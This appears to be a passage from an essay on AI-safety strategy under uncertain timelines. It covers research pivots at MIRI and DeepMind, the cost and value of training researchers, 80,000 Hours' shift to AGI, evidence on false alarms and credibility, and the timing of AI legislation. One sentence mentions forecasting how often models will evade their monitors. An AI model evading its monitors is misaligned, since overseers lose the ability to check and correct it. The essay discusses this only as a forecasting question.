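MIRI has changed course several times and explained why. Its long-running program, Agent Foundations, used mathematics to study problems such as how an AI can reason about itself and about a world larger than it is. In 2017 MIRI started a second line of research alongside it, looking for an alternative to the way developers train neural networks. MIRI was in a hurry and thought good engineers from many backgrounds could speed up the new work.

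In 2018, MIRI stopped routinely publishing its research and began keeping most results private unless it had a specific reason to release them. It wanted to make progress without stopping to explain half-formed ideas, and it feared that some insights would help others build more capable AI. Short timelines do not explain that fear, because Soares thought the concern mattered less if AGI was close. He expected the policy to make it harder for MIRI to recruit, raise money and get useful criticism.

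Demski wrote in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* (2024) that he had come to think MIRI's secrecy had slowed the research considerably. Another researcher, quoted in *I Would Have Solved Alignment, But I Was Worried That Would Advance Timelines*, thought MIRI had been too cautious and should have shared more.

In December 2020, MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* announced that the main project in the new line had "largely failed". Soares did not know whether to blame the team's execution, the difficulty of the problem or the underlying theory. MIRI stopped the work partly because he thought it was moving too slowly given how soon AGI might arrive. Some staff left, some tried to rescue the research and others explored new ideas.

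Outsiders cannot judge how much was lost by stopping the project, because most of the work was private. In an end-of-year update, MIRI (2024) put its total spending for 2020 at $7.7 million, so the project cost at most that much that year. In a discussion of MIRI's 2025 fundraiser, an employee, Duncan Sabien, gave his personal view of a research push that he dated to 2020 and 2021. He thought it had been the right bet but had produced essentially nothing. If he is right, little was lost by stopping.

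The next change came in January 2024, when MIRI (2024) announced that policy and communications would probably take priority over research. It had lost hope that anyone would find a technical solution in time, and had found the public and policymakers more receptive than it expected. In a fall 2023 poll, its researchers' median forecast was that AGI was nine years away. That would leave time for many slow projects, so MIRI's pessimism must also have come from how hard it thought alignment was.

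Lisa Thiergart of MIRI disagreed in a note to the announcement, arguing that research was MIRI's greater strength in the medium to long term. She wanted more technical work that could support regulation, such as research on safety standards.

MIRI's Agent Foundations team left at the end of June 2024. According to MIRI, Soares and co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky had become increasingly pessimistic that such work would yield significant results in the time available. MIRI had considered giving the team a new focus, or hosting it as an independent group with its own funding, before deciding to part ways. In its end-of-year update, MIRI nonetheless projected that its spending would rise from $5.6 million in 2024 to between $6.5 million and $7 million in 2025.

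Demski planned to continue much the same research after the team left, but more than a month later he had no funding. He had also lost much of his research time in the first half of the year to discussions about the team's future, and then to grant and job applications. The team's published results remain available, and Sabien considers them a clear success, but nobody can know what its members would have discovered if they had stayed together.

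Readers of MIRI's announcement disagreed about the loss. One at first opposed the decision because AI might soon speed up this kind of theory, and the research should be ready to take advantage. After talking to the team, that reader decided the team would be better off independent than inside an organization with little hope for its work. Another asked why a group that wanted to pause AI development would stop funding research that could use the extra time. MIRI replied that it still sponsored some alignment research, but that its leaders did not have enough hope for Agent Foundations in particular.

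### DeepMind's turn to pragmatic interpretability

Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside AI models, made a less drastic switch. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025), Neel Nanda, Josh Engels and colleagues wrote that the team had moved away from trying to fully reverse-engineer models and would instead choose specific safety problems and measure its progress on tasks that stood in for them.

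Disappointing results were a major reason. Earlier in 2025 the team had cut back its work on sparse autoencoders, a tool for separating a model's internal activity into parts that people can understand. A much simpler method had done better at detecting harmful intent in users' requests. The team also thought models had become capable enough for researchers to study many worrying behaviors directly.

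The team kept its staff and found that their skills and tools carried over to the new problems, so it could return to the older goal more easily than MIRI could reassemble Agent Foundations. Other researchers also continued to pursue full understanding. Within days, Leo Gao of OpenAI defended that goal in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, arguing that the field was finding simpler and more faithful explanations of how models work.

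## What happens to the training of researchers

DeepMind's interpretability team could turn to new problems quickly because its members already knew how to do research. Training someone to that level takes months or years and uses the time of experienced people who could be doing safety work themselves, so it is an obvious thing to cut when timelines shorten.

### From first interest to independent research

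Students often start in a university group, whose introductory program lasts about a term. People who already have a career may move faster. Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers nonprofit 80,000 Hours, told the podcast host Zershaaneh Qureshi in May 2026 that someone with no AI background could get a job in operations, communications or policy within a couple of months. He suggests doing the core reading, taking a course from the training organization BlueDot, talking to many people in the field and completing a project to show employers.

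Employers can be much slower. *New talent is coming to AI safety* draws on 25 interviews with job-seekers, hiring managers and others in the field. One senior candidate went through eight stages over eight months for a job managing a small team. Another organization had 670 applicants for a single post. Posts still stay empty for months, partly because some organizations would rather leave a job open than hire the wrong person.

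Technical researchers usually need an apprenticeship. MATS (Machine Alignment, Transparency & Security) is a fellowship that pairs newcomers with mentors from AI companies and research groups. According to MATS's *Summer 2026*, the main program takes 10 to 12 weeks full time. Fellows can then apply for a funded extension of 6 to 12 months, and about 80% of recent applicants got one.

The wait is longer when counted from the application. MATS closed applications for its winter 2027 cohort on 6 September 2026, and the program starts on 19 January. A fellow who gets an extension will finish 14 to 20 months after applying.

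*MATS fellow selection* (2026), an analysis of admissions data, reports about 2,200 applicants and 120 offers for summer 2026. It also shows that the best applicants are hard to identify. In three earlier cohorts, applications explained only 8 to 34% of the variation in mentors' later ratings, and a coding test predicted who got in but not how well they did.

MATS reports that 75% of its fellows from before 2026 now work in AI alignment, transparency or security. Some would have found such work anyway. In a survey described in *Where do MATS alumni go?*, former fellows cited professional connections and a stronger résumé as benefits more often than new skills. The most engaged alumni were the most likely to reply, so the survey probably overstates the program's benefits. But if its ranking of those benefits is right, much of a fellowship's value comes from helping capable people find jobs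 sooner.

A doctorate takes about five years. 80,000 Hours' *AI safety technical research* recommends one from a top-ten machine learning program as a route to leading research, but says strong software engineers could apply for research jobs right away. *How to be an AI safety research engineer* advises doctoral students to accept a lab's offer if it involves real research, and adds that starting a doctorate without finishing it is sometimes worthwhile.

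### A model of the value of training

A trainee takes up a mentor's time now and produces research later, unless transformative AI arrives first. The expected benefit of training someone is the chance that they finish in time multiplied by the number of productive years that would follow.

Suppose transformative AI has the same chance of arriving each year if it hasn't arrived already. If the average wait is M years and training takes L years, the chance of finishing before it arrives is e^(−L/M). Anyone who finishes can expect another M productive years, because the expected wait is still M years. The expected benefit of training is therefore M × e^(−L/M) productive years.

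A short distribution with an average wait of 4 years gives a 50% chance of arrival within 2.8 years. A long one with an average wait of 20 years gives a 22% chance within 5 years, close to Ord's estimate of one in five.

For the cost, suppose each trainee takes a tenth of a mentor's time, and a mentor produces as much in a year as a new researcher does in three. Mentoring stops if AI arrives during the training. The last two columns count in years of a new researcher's work:

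| Training and timelines | Chance of finishing in time | Expected benefit | Expected mentoring cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six-month fellowship, short | 88% | 3.53 | 0.14 |
| Five-year doctorate, short | 29% | 1.15 | 0.86 |
| Six-month fellowship, long | 98% | 19.51 | 0.15 |
| Five-year doctorate, long | 78% | 15.58 | 1.33 |

Mentoring uses up about three-quarters of the doctorate's benefit if timelines are short, but less than a tenth if they are long. Leaving mentoring aside, the extra training is justified under short timelines only if someone with a doctorate does at least 3.1 times as much good per year as someone with only a fellowship. Under long timelines, 1.25 times as much is enough, which is easy to believe if the doctorate turns a competent assistant into someone who can lead a team.

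The model counts no research done before graduation, so it understates the value of a doctorate. If doctoral students do half as much useful work as new researchers, the benefit under short timelines rises from 1.15 to 2.57. A student who chooses a thesis on a current safety problem therefore loses much less if AI arrives early than one who spends the first years on preparation.

It also overstates the benefit of fellowships. For someone who needs 18 months from application to the end of an extension, the benefit under short timelines falls from 3.53 to 2.75.

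A student with short timelines and one year left in a doctorate has a 78% chance of finishing in time. Finishing is worthwhile if the degree would make each later year at least 1.28 times as productive as leaving now would.

### Stopping too early or too late

Suppose universities stop admitting doctoral students in AI safety from 2027 to 2029 because advanced AI seems close, then start again in 2030 because it no longer does. With five-year degrees, nobody graduates from 2032 to 2034. Doubling admissions in 2030 would produce a large class in 2035, but extra funding could not make those students graduate sooner.

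Hiring from other fields could fill part of the gap. The 670 applicants for one post suggest that many people would come. But someone has to judge their work and supervise them, and the interviews in *New talent is coming to AI safety* suggest that organizations already struggle to do this. Interviewers sometimes lacked experience in the job they were filling, and several organizations could not interpret credentials from outside the field. If the field had stopped training people, it would have fewer supervisors when new hires increased the need for them.

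Fellowships would recover faster. A program that closed for a year could probably produce new researchers within about 18 months of reopening, as long as its mentors were still willing to take part.

Continuing for too long wastes those mentors' time. If 120 fellows each take a tenth of a mentor's time for 12 weeks, a cohort takes up 144 weeks, or about three working years. MATS moved to three cohorts a year in 2026, so cohorts of that size would take up eight or nine years of work annually from some of the field's most experienced people, not counting the time they spend choosing applicants. If a dangerous model were months from release, they might do more good by testing it.

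Mentoring fellows takes less time from mentors' own research than it seems to, because fellows often work on problems their mentors want solved. The MATS fellowship also employs research managers, who check in with fellows and help them when projects stall. Doctoral supervision is harder to wind down, since a supervisor commits to each student for several years. If concern about short timelines grows steadily, the field should therefore stop taking on doctoral students well before it closes its fellowships.

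### 80,000 Hours concentrates on AGI

80,000 Hours helps people choose careers that address the world's largest problems. It developed within effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. In a 2024 survey of the movement, 59% of respondents said 80,000 Hours had been important in getting them involved, so its choices affect who starts training as a researcher.

In March 2025, 80,000 Hours announced that it would put its proactive effort into helping the transition to AGI go well. It had ranked AI as the most pressing problem since 2016, but had since come to consider AGI by 2030 plausible, much sooner than most of its staff would have predicted five years earlier. It also wanted to help people influence AI before laws and norms were settled.

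It kept its old articles online and went ahead with a general career guide, but said it would probably publish no new articles unrelated to AGI for the foreseeable future. It also planned to do little or no research on careers in other areas, and to be more selective about listing jobs in them. About 80% of its podcast episodes over the next two years would be about AI, up from 12 of 38 in 2024.

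Many readers welcomed the change, and some thought it overdue. The critics included people who worked with newcomers. An organizer at the University of Chicago said the student group there would probably stop sending new members to 80,000 Hours for advice, because many had not yet chosen a cause. Another reader had found effective altruism through the site while looking for ways to do good, and would have skipped a site about AI. He later came to consider existential risk a top priority and made AI the largest part of his donations.

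Several commenters wanted a separate organization for AI, leaving the trusted general one in place. Staff replied that building a new organization would take too long, and that the existing site did not reflect how urgent they thought AI was. They accepted that the audience might shrink. Chana Messinger, a new employee, supported the change but acknowledged that it could be "eating the seed corn".

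Six months later, in its review of 2023 to mid-2025, 80,000 Hours (2025) judged that the shift had "gone well internally" and had raised energy and excitement. It admitted that a longer review would have been less positive. Advisers had raised their bar for applicants, which cut calls by about 20%, and had begun approaching people who could contribute to AI safety soon (those with a smaller L in the model).

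In 2025, people had already spent more than twice as many hours with 80,000 Hours' material as in all of 2024, mostly because of its videos. But this total doesn't show how many students gave up on the site because it no longer covered their interests. 80,000 Hours' *Half-year update* reports about 181 newly discovered placements through the job board, and more weak applicants than in 2024. These figures can't settle the critics' objection either, because any loss of future researchers would take years to appear.

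80,000 Hours has since grown to 50 staff, and in May 2026 Koehler's *80,000 Hours is hiring a lot right now* advertised eight more positions. In a strategy published the same month, 80,000 Hours (2026) keeps its focus on AI and says it would change course if it stopped believing that AI was the most pressing problem.

A commenter called untanglerfish had asked for a firmer commitment, such as a promise to return to the broader mission if AI investment or progress fell below a stated level by 2030. The 2026 strategy sets no such level, which makes a return harder to predict. Student groups that need general career advice have to plan without knowing whether it will happen.

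### When AI does the research

Training may lose its value before transformative AI arrives if AI can already do the work the trainee is learning. If the November forecast of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 is right, someone who starts a doctorate that January will graduate at least four years after the milestone.

Until AI can do a whole job, it can make the people who do the rest of it more valuable. Todd's example is radiologists, who spend only about a third of their time analyzing images. AI is good at that part, yet employment of radiologists has risen. He also describes how such growth can later reverse. Cash machines halved the staff a bank branch needed, which made branches cheaper to open, and the number of tellers rose for 20 years. It fell only when smartphones let customers bank online.

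Research could go through both stages much faster. If AI did nine-tenths of a researcher's work and took almost none of the researcher's time, they could finish up to ten times as many projects. Someone would still have to choose a good question for each project and notice when the answer was wrong. Todd says engineers who review AI-written code are busier and more valuable than ever, and the same may be true of researchers who can check AI-run experiments.

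But this also increases the amount of research lost to mentoring. Suppose AI helps experienced researchers most, so that a mentor's year is now worth ten of a new researcher's instead of three. Under short timelines, mentoring a doctoral student would then take mentor time worth 2.85 years of a new researcher's work, for a net gain of only 1.15 years. Mentoring a fellow would take 0.47 years' worth, for a net gain of 3.53. Under long timelines, the doctorate would still be worthwhile, taking 4.42 years' worth for a net gain of 15.58. If AI helps newcomers just as much as mentors, the original figures stand. Todd's examples don't show which is true of safety research.

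AI could also save mentors time, though perhaps less than it first appears. By 2025, 80,000 Hours had cut the human work in a search for job candidates from 2–5 hours to as little as five minutes. Later that year it shifted its effort from fully automated searches back to searches by people assisted by AI, because it thought a few excellent searches were worth more than many good ones.

Research judgment is hard to learn without doing research. Students learn to recognize a bad experiment partly by running experiments themselves, so an organization that gives all its junior work to AI may have nobody able to check that work ten years later. This hardly matters if timelines are short, but if they are long, giving away the junior work is another way of stopping the training of researchers too early.

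Training programs can respond by teaching people to direct and check AI from the start. MATS already tests applicants to its empirical track on research taste as well as technical skill. It has also doubled the computing budget it offers each fellow, from $12,000 in summer 2026 to $24,000 for winter 2027.

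## What failed urgency costs in credibility

If AI turns out to be far off, a student who quietly left a doctorate for faster work has lost the degree. A campaigner who told ministers and journalists that time was short may also have lost their trust, which the campaigner may need later when the danger really is close. This loss adds to C_early, the cost of switching too early.

With the student's costs of 1 and 4, the threshold was 20%. If a failed public warning adds a cost of 0.5 in lost trust, the threshold for going public is 1.5 / (1.5 + 4), or about 27%. At 23%, a group should change its own work but hold off on a public campaign. The extra cost depends on how listeners treat warnings that don't come true.

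### Four meanings of "crying wolf"

Aesop's shepherd boy knew there was no wolf. People now use the phrase much more loosely, for at least four kinds of warning:

- A lie: the speaker doesn't believe the warning.
- An overstatement: someone who thinks transformative AI is 20% likely by 2028 tells the public that it will arrive by 2028.
- An honest warning about something unlikely: the same person says 20%, and 2028 passes without transformative AI. If 20% is right, this will happen four times in five.
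- A warning that worked: programmers spent more than a decade fixing software that stored years as two digits. Little went wrong on 1 January 2000, and many people decided that the danger had never been real.

Only people who lie or overstate their confidence have done anything wrong, but in all four cases the listener sees that the predicted harm did not happen. Critics have made similar complaints about swine flu warnings and climate deadlines.

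People disagree about what counts as a false alarm. Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015), in *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, asked people in areas with recent tornadoes or tornado warnings to define the term. About 41% described a reasonable warning about a storm that then changed. Another 35% described a warning given without good reason, and some of them accused forecasters of lying.

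### How many false alarms are worth it

Katja Grace, a researcher who studies the future of AI, defends honest warnings with arithmetic. If a wolf attack is a hundred times as bad as answering an alarm, it is worth putting up with as many as 99 false alarms to stop one attack. Answering all hundred alarms is then as bad as the attack, so people should come whenever the chance of a wolf is above 1%. The threshold formula gives the same result. If answering a false alarm is a loss of 1, ignoring a real one is a loss of 99 (100 for the attack, minus 1 for the saved trip), and 1 / (1 + 99) is 1%.

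One reader objected that the shepherd has more at stake than his neighbors. If losing the flock is only ten times as bad for the neighbors as a wasted trip, they should come only when the chance of a wolf is above 10%, or at most nine false alarms for each real one. On a night with a 5% chance, the shepherd should call even though the neighbors should stay in bed. If he calls on many such nights, they will stop coming, even when he can see the wolf.

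Suppose a shepherd faces 100 nights a year with a 2% chance of a wolf and 20 nights with a 30% chance. If he gives the same shout on all 120 nights, only about eight of his calls (under 7%) will be real, so his neighbors do better by ignoring him. If he shouts only on the 20 dangerous nights, they will come and stop about six attacks a year, leaving about two on the other nights.

The shepherd could do better still by telling his neighbors the odds and asking for less when the odds are low. At a 2% chance of a wolf, a neighbor should be willing to go to up to a fifth of the trouble of a full trip, perhaps by lending a dog for the night. Likewise, a campaigner who thinks there is a 10% chance of transformative AI within two years could ask a minister for a reporting rule instead of a halt to development. The minister may need a much higher probability than the campaigner does before agreeing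 to anything expensive.

### What researchers have measured

In classic laboratory experiments, the psychologist Shlomo Breznitz threatened volunteers with painful shocks and then canceled them. In one design, a series of warnings gave volunteers three minutes to protect themselves, and most of those who did so acted as soon as the first warning began. According to Nautilus' *Crying Wolf in an Age of Alarms*, Breznitz found that every false alarm made the warning system seem less trustworthy.

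Tornado warnings provide a test outside the laboratory, because about three-quarters of US warnings are false alarms and the proportion varies from place to place. *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Simmons and Sutter, 2009) analyzed tornadoes from 1986 to 2004. Where the proportion of false alarms was one standard deviation higher, they estimated that a comparable tornado would kill 12 to 29% more people and injure 14 to 32% more.

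They also concluded that the National Weather Service could not reduce total deaths by warning more readily. It would catch more tornadoes, but the extra false alarms would lead to about as many deaths as the extra warnings prevented. In signal detection terms, better evidence would help, but moving the criterion for issuing a warning would not.

Later researchers asked people how they had responded to warnings, because death counts don't show whether the victims had ignored one. Trainor and colleagues interviewed 804 people by telephone, each within about a month of one of 17 weather events between 2008 and 2010. People in counties with more false alarms were less likely to have protected themselves. The researchers estimated by regression that a rise of ten percentage points in a county's false-alarm ratio cut the odds of taking any action by about 18%.

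Strangely, people's own impressions of how often false alarms happened did not predict how they acted. About 65% rated the frequency at 1 or 2 on a ten-point scale, although most areas had false alarm ratios above 50%. Trainor and colleagues urged caution about their result, and only 11% of the households they tried to survey took part.

Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, found that a county's actual false-alarm ratio did not predict whether people took protective action. In their four surveys of 4,162 people in the southeastern United States, those who thought false alarms were common were more likely to act. But the average ratio in these counties was about 87%, so the surveys provide little evidence about places where most warnings come true.

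In *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making*, LeClerc and Joslyn (2015) controlled the rate of false alarms. Students played road managers who decided on each of 60 nights whether to spend $1,000 on salt or risk a $5,000 penalty if the road froze, so salting was worthwhile when the chance of freezing was above 20%. A computer advised some students to salt at a 10% chance and others at 20, 30 or 40%. The share of its recommendations to salt that were false alarms ranged from 68% at the lowest threshold to 53% at the highest.

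Raising the computer's threshold for recommending salt from a 20% to a 30% chance of frost made no significant difference to how closely students followed its advice. They followed it less at 10%, when it recommended salt almost every night, and at 40%, when it missed many frosts. Telling students the probability of frost along with the advice helped more than reducing false alarms did. At the 20% threshold, it raised compliance from 1.11 to 1.20 on a scale where 1 meant the advice had no influence. Even the computer that recommended salt least often was wrong about half the time it did so, so the experiment does not show how people treat a source that is usually right.

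Failing to warn of a danger also reduces trust. In an online experiment that Nautilus describes, Katharina Hembach-Stunden and colleagues gave people forecasts for ten seasons and points to spend on protection. People spent less when forecasts often gave false alarms than when they were accurate. When forecasts often missed extreme seasons, people spent more, whatever the forecast was, because they had stopped believing reassuring forecasts. An expert who says that transformative AI is decades away therefore also risks credibility.

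### Warnings about a single event

People can tell within hours whether a tornado warning was right, and in some counties they hear dozens of them. A forecast about AI in 2030 can't be checked for years, and a minister who hears it may leave office first. After a false tornado alarm, people may doubt the forecaster, but they still believe that tornadoes exist. When a predicted date for transformative AI passes without it, listeners may decide that the whole idea was a fantasy.

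Lim told Nautilus that people's responses to familiar tornadoes may be a poor guide to their response to an unprecedented dam failure. Some evidence comes from Carnation, Washington, where a siren falsely announced the failure of an upstream dam eight times in about four years. The first time, residents jammed the roads trying to escape. The mayor drove to the evacuation site after each alarm and found that nobody else was coming.

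In January 2018, a false missile alert told people in Hawaii to take shelter immediately, and the correction came 38 minutes later. In a later survey, at least one person said they could never trust the state's emergency agency again, while others said they would be better prepared next time. UCI News describes a study of Twitter messages that found anxiety persisted after officials said the alert was false.

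These two cases are closer to AI than tornadoes are, and they suggest that people may react to one false alarm in opposite ways but mostly stop responding after several. They are only two cases, though, and in both somebody set off the alarm by mistake, which is not comparable to a forecaster giving a 20% chance of an event that then doesn't happen.

### Whether AI safety advocates have cried wolf

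Kevin Roose, a *New York Times* columnist, has said that AI safety advocates have a crying-wolf problem because companies keep releasing systems that don't end the world. A writer who shares the advocates' concerns tested this by asking on Twitter for specific predictions of AI catastrophe that had already failed. Nobody produced one that met the writer's standard. Fewer than 10,000 people saw the request, and many of them probably agreed with the writer, so the search may have missed some failed predictions.

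The writer found proposals that looked excessive in hindsight. In 2023 The Future Society, a nonprofit, recommended strict controls for a class of models that began at 10^23 training operations, although developers had already released models above that threshold. The public can easily mistake proposing a rule for predicting disaster without it.

It is too early to call many of the best-known warnings wrong. In 2023 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning, expected AI smarter than humans within 5 to 20 years, so until 2043 nobody can show that he was wrong.

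In 2023, some people who took the risk seriously worried that the warnings had succeeded too early. If transformative AI was more than a decade away, the alarm might look silly by 2028, just as the real danger was approaching. Others replied that AI would keep doing impressive things even if transformative AI took another 20 or 30 years, so few people would think the warnings foolish. Events so far have favored that reply, but progress since 2023 has been fast, and a long period of slow progress would be a much harder test.

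### The backlash after GPT-5

OpenAI's release of GPT-5 in August 2025 was a brief version of that test. Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, had compared the model to an expert with a doctorate in every subject. The model set benchmark records, but many users found it disappointing. David Sacks, who led AI policy in the Trump White House, said "the Doomer narratives were wrong". His colleague Sriram Krishnan called the idea of imminent AGI harmful and said events had effectively disproved it.

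Obsolete's *The Doomers Feel Undeterred* draws on interviews with 20 people who study or advocate AI safety. Most of those asked about timelines had lengthened theirs slightly. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, said the case for concern had never depended on AGI being imminent. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, thought that even AGI within 30 years would justify having many people work on safety. Kokotajlo, whose forecast was among those the two officials had criticized, called their posts "deranged and/or dishonest".

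GPT-5 was fair evidence for somewhat longer timelines, but it could not disprove *AI 2027*, which described events still more than a year away. Altman had done more than any safety advocate to raise expectations of the model, yet the advocates took the blame when it fell short.

The effect on policy is harder to judge. Obsolete places Sacks and Krishnan among people who feared that overregulation would stifle AI, so they might have opposed new rules even if GPT-5 had been a great success. In that case, the disappointment over GPT-5 only gave them another argument for a view they already held. It could have mattered more to officials who had not yet decided.

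### Selling AI by warning about it

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who wants much more work on safety, argues in *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity* that people who proclaimed AGI was near did a different kind of harm by giving AI companies free publicity. In his view, they helped make the companies rich, convinced the US government that it had to have the technology, even for war, and drew attention away from present harms such as cybercrime and misinformation. He fears that nobody will listen when AGI does arrive.

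Marcus's main complaint is that powerful people believed the warnings and drew the wrong conclusion, which is the opposite of losing credibility. Both could happen if officials believe that AI is powerful but dismiss the people who say it is dangerous. But Marcus offers no way to separate the effect of the warnings from that of the companies' own marketing. METR's measurements of faster progress have since weakened his case that short timelines were absurd, but not his point about publicity.

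Ord warns about a narrower problem, naming particular years. A headline that gave only Kokotajlo's most likely year, 2028, would have an almost three-in-four chance of looking wrong, even if his March 2026 forecast was sound. The title of *AI 2027* caused the same problem.

### What happened when Jacob Coxon resigned

Failed warnings do not seem to use up a fixed stock of public attention. In September 2026, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and wrote that the people building AI believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Fortune (2026) reported more than 100 million views of his post within days. A very similar post by Jan Leike, who left OpenAI in May 2024, had drawn 6.1 million. Mrinank Sharma's resignation from Anthropic in February 2026 had reached about a million in its first two days.

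These figures rule out a simple version of the depletion claim, in which the GPT-5 backlash left the public too tired of warnings to notice another one a year later. But view counts don't show whether readers believed the post, and AI had improved a great deal since 2024. Coxon might have reached or persuaded more people if nobody had overstated the danger before. Earlier warnings may equally have prepared the public to take him seriously.

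Some powerful people did respond. Senator Bernie Sanders agreed with Coxon and said he would soon introduce legislation to pause AI development. Evan Hubinger, a senior safety researcher at Anthropic, put the risk of human extinction within the next decade above 10%. Cal Newport, a writer who has often criticized AI hype, was stunned that employees would say such things about a product their own company was still building.

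Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) reports an old charge from critics that Anthropic and OpenAI exaggerate the danger to raise their valuations and to invite regulation that would protect them from competitors. Fortune (2026) notes that skeptics see such talk as a way to make the products seem all-powerful. This suspicion doesn't depend on any failed prediction, since a company can face it the first time it gives a warning, and a perfect forecasting record would not remove it.

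A warning is more credible when the person making it has given something up. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), Coxon left two months before his shares would have vested, so he no longer gained from a higher valuation. A commentary in Fortune (2026) gave him credit for this but complained that his warning lacked detail. His sacrifice is evidence that he was sincere, but he could still be wrong about the risk.

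According to SiliconANGLE, the investor Azeem Azhar wrote that if Anthropic truly believed in the danger, the danger should appear in its S-1, the document a company files with US regulators before selling shares to the public. A company has little reason to exaggerate a danger there, because the readers are deciding whether to buy its shares.

### Ways to warn without losing trust

People who warn about natural hazards have faced these problems for longer. PrepareCenter (2023) advises them to define what counts as a false alarm, state uncertainty routinely, explain why false alarms happen, and admit to the public what they don't know. For AI, this would mean giving a probability distribution instead of a date.

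LeClerc and Joslyn's results support stating probabilities, with one complication. In an earlier experiment with a similar task, students who saw the chance of frost made better decisions overall than students who saw only a temperature. But when that chance was about 20%, just high enough to justify salting, they salted less often, perhaps because a one-in-five risk sounds small enough to ignore. In a further experiment, students who received both the probability and a recommendation made better decisions than those who saw only a temperature, and they were no more likely to skip salt when they needed it. A campaigner could likewise say that AGI is 20% likely by 2028 and that this is enough to justify a particular law.

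Some advocates think such hedging is a mistake. One argued that careful language cannot produce urgent political action, and that overconfidence damages credibility only with technical experts. The GPT-5 episode counts against the second claim, since two of the loudest complaints came from White House officials.

Grace's own remedy is to score predictions and keep the record. The Brier score, a common measure, is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the result, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better. Suppose three people are asked about five dangers, and one of the five comes true:

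| Probability given each time | Brier score |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.20 |
| 20% | 0.16 |
| 100% | 0.80 |

The person who said 20% gave four warnings that came to nothing, yet scores better than the one who never warned. Anyone who keeps saying disaster will come eventually, with no date or probability, can't be scored, and listeners have good reason to discount them.

Transformative AI will arrive at most once, so forecasters need a track record on smaller questions first. Lifland and Kokotajlo, for example, graded *AI 2027* against the events of 2025. A track record applies only to the person who made the forecasts, so it doesn't protect a careful forecaster from critics who quote the movement's most careless member as if that person spoke for everyone.

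Forecasters can also say in advance what would count against them. The writer who searched for failed predictions accepted that it would be fair to say AI safety advocates had cried wolf if no AI capable of disempowering humanity appeared within ten years. Valentine has proposed a date in 2028 for reconsidering short timelines. Such tests work best with stated probabilities. If one forecaster gives an 80% chance of AGI by the end of 2030, another gives 20%, and AGI has not arrived by then, the result favors the second forecaster by 4 to 1. That would count heavily against the first forecaster, but it would not prove that AGI is decades away.

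Predictions of extinction are hard to judge by their outcomes. If Hubinger puts the risk at 10% over the next decade and a skeptic puts it at 1%, they give survival a 90% and a 99% chance respectively. Ten safe years would therefore favor the skeptic by only 1.1 to 1, and if extinction happened, nobody would survive to credit Hubinger. Someone with his view can earn or lose credibility much sooner by predicting what would come before a catastrophe, such as how much research AI will do by a given year or how often models will evade their monitors.

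## How late switching misses chances to make policy

The cost of switching too late, C_late in the formula, includes the loss of laws that could have passed if people had started working on them sooner. Legislatures follow fixed calendars, and politicians rarely pay attention to one subject for long.

### Kingdon's policy windows

In 1984 the political scientist John Kingdon set out to explain why some ideas become policy while others wait for decades. Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026) traces his account to an earlier "garbage can" model, in which problems, solutions, people and chances to decide exist independently and combine unpredictably. Kingdon described three streams that run through politics side by side:

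- Problems: conditions that people think the government should deal with, often because of a disaster.
- Policies: proposals that specialists draft and revise, sometimes for years before anyone in power is interested.
- Politics: elections, the public mood and changes in who holds office.

A policy window is a short period in which people are paying close attention to a problem, a workable solution exists, and policymakers have both a motive and an opportunity to choose it (Cairney and Zahariadis, 2016). Most windows close before anyone can use them. Attention often jumps to another problem before anyone can design a solution from scratch, so somebody has to prepare one beforehand.

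The theory is better at explaining laws than at predicting them. Cairney (2017), in *Three habits of successful policy entrepreneurs*, complains that most scholars apply it superficially, and its concepts are flexible enough to fit almost any law after it has passed. A campaigner can't use them to predict when the next window will open or how long it will last. Kingdon also mainly explained how subjects reach the agenda. Zohlnhöfer and Herweg, in *Alive and Kicking at 40*, describe how later researchers extended the theory to the stages that follow, where a bill that has reached the agenda can still fail.

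### Working backwards from the date of need

If a proposal has to be ready in advance, there is a last date on which starting it is still useful:

last useful start = date of need − (time to draft + time to pass + time to bring into force)

Some rules are needed sooner than others. A limit on recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI, has to apply before AI takes over AI research, while a rule about compensating victims can come later.

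The EU's AI Act shows how long making policy can take. The European Commission proposed it in April 2021, and it came into force in August 2024. The Commission's powers to enforce the rules on general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, began only in August 2026.

California moved faster but needed two attempts. State Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. According to *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026), the bill would have required developers of the most powerful models to test them for safety, hire outside auditors every year and keep the ability to shut the models down promptly. Both chambers passed it, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. That day his office announced that he had asked experts to study the risks of the most advanced models and would work with the legislature on the subject in its next session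 (Governor of California, 2024).

Exactly a year later, Newsom signed SB 53, a narrower bill that Wiener had introduced in January 2025. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom signs SB 53* (2025) lists its main provisions. Large developers must publish a safety framework, whistleblowers get legal protection, and companies and the public can report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The law took effect in January 2026.

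Suppose people need a rule by 1 July 2027, halfway through the year in which Lifland and colleagues expect a Superhuman AI Researcher. These precedents give the following starting dates:

| Precedent | Time from first text to effect | Last useful start |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, until enforcement powers began | 5 years 3 months | spring 2022 |
| EU AI Act, until it came into force | 3 years 3 months | spring 2024 |
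| California, with a veto and a second bill | 1 year 11 months | early 2025 |
| California, SB 53 alone | about 1 year | early 2026 |

The first date is more than half a year before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Moses notes that California bills usually take effect the following January, so California's dates are earlier than simple subtraction would give. A bill that misses one year's session takes effect a whole year later. An ordinary bill introduced in January 2027 would probably apply from January 2028.

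The table also leaves out drafting time. The Commission published a white paper on AI more than a year before it proposed the Act, and SB 53 drew on a report by the experts Newsom convened after the veto. Some laws also take effect long after a governor signs them. Newsom recently approved a registry of AI auditors, but it doesn't start until 2029.

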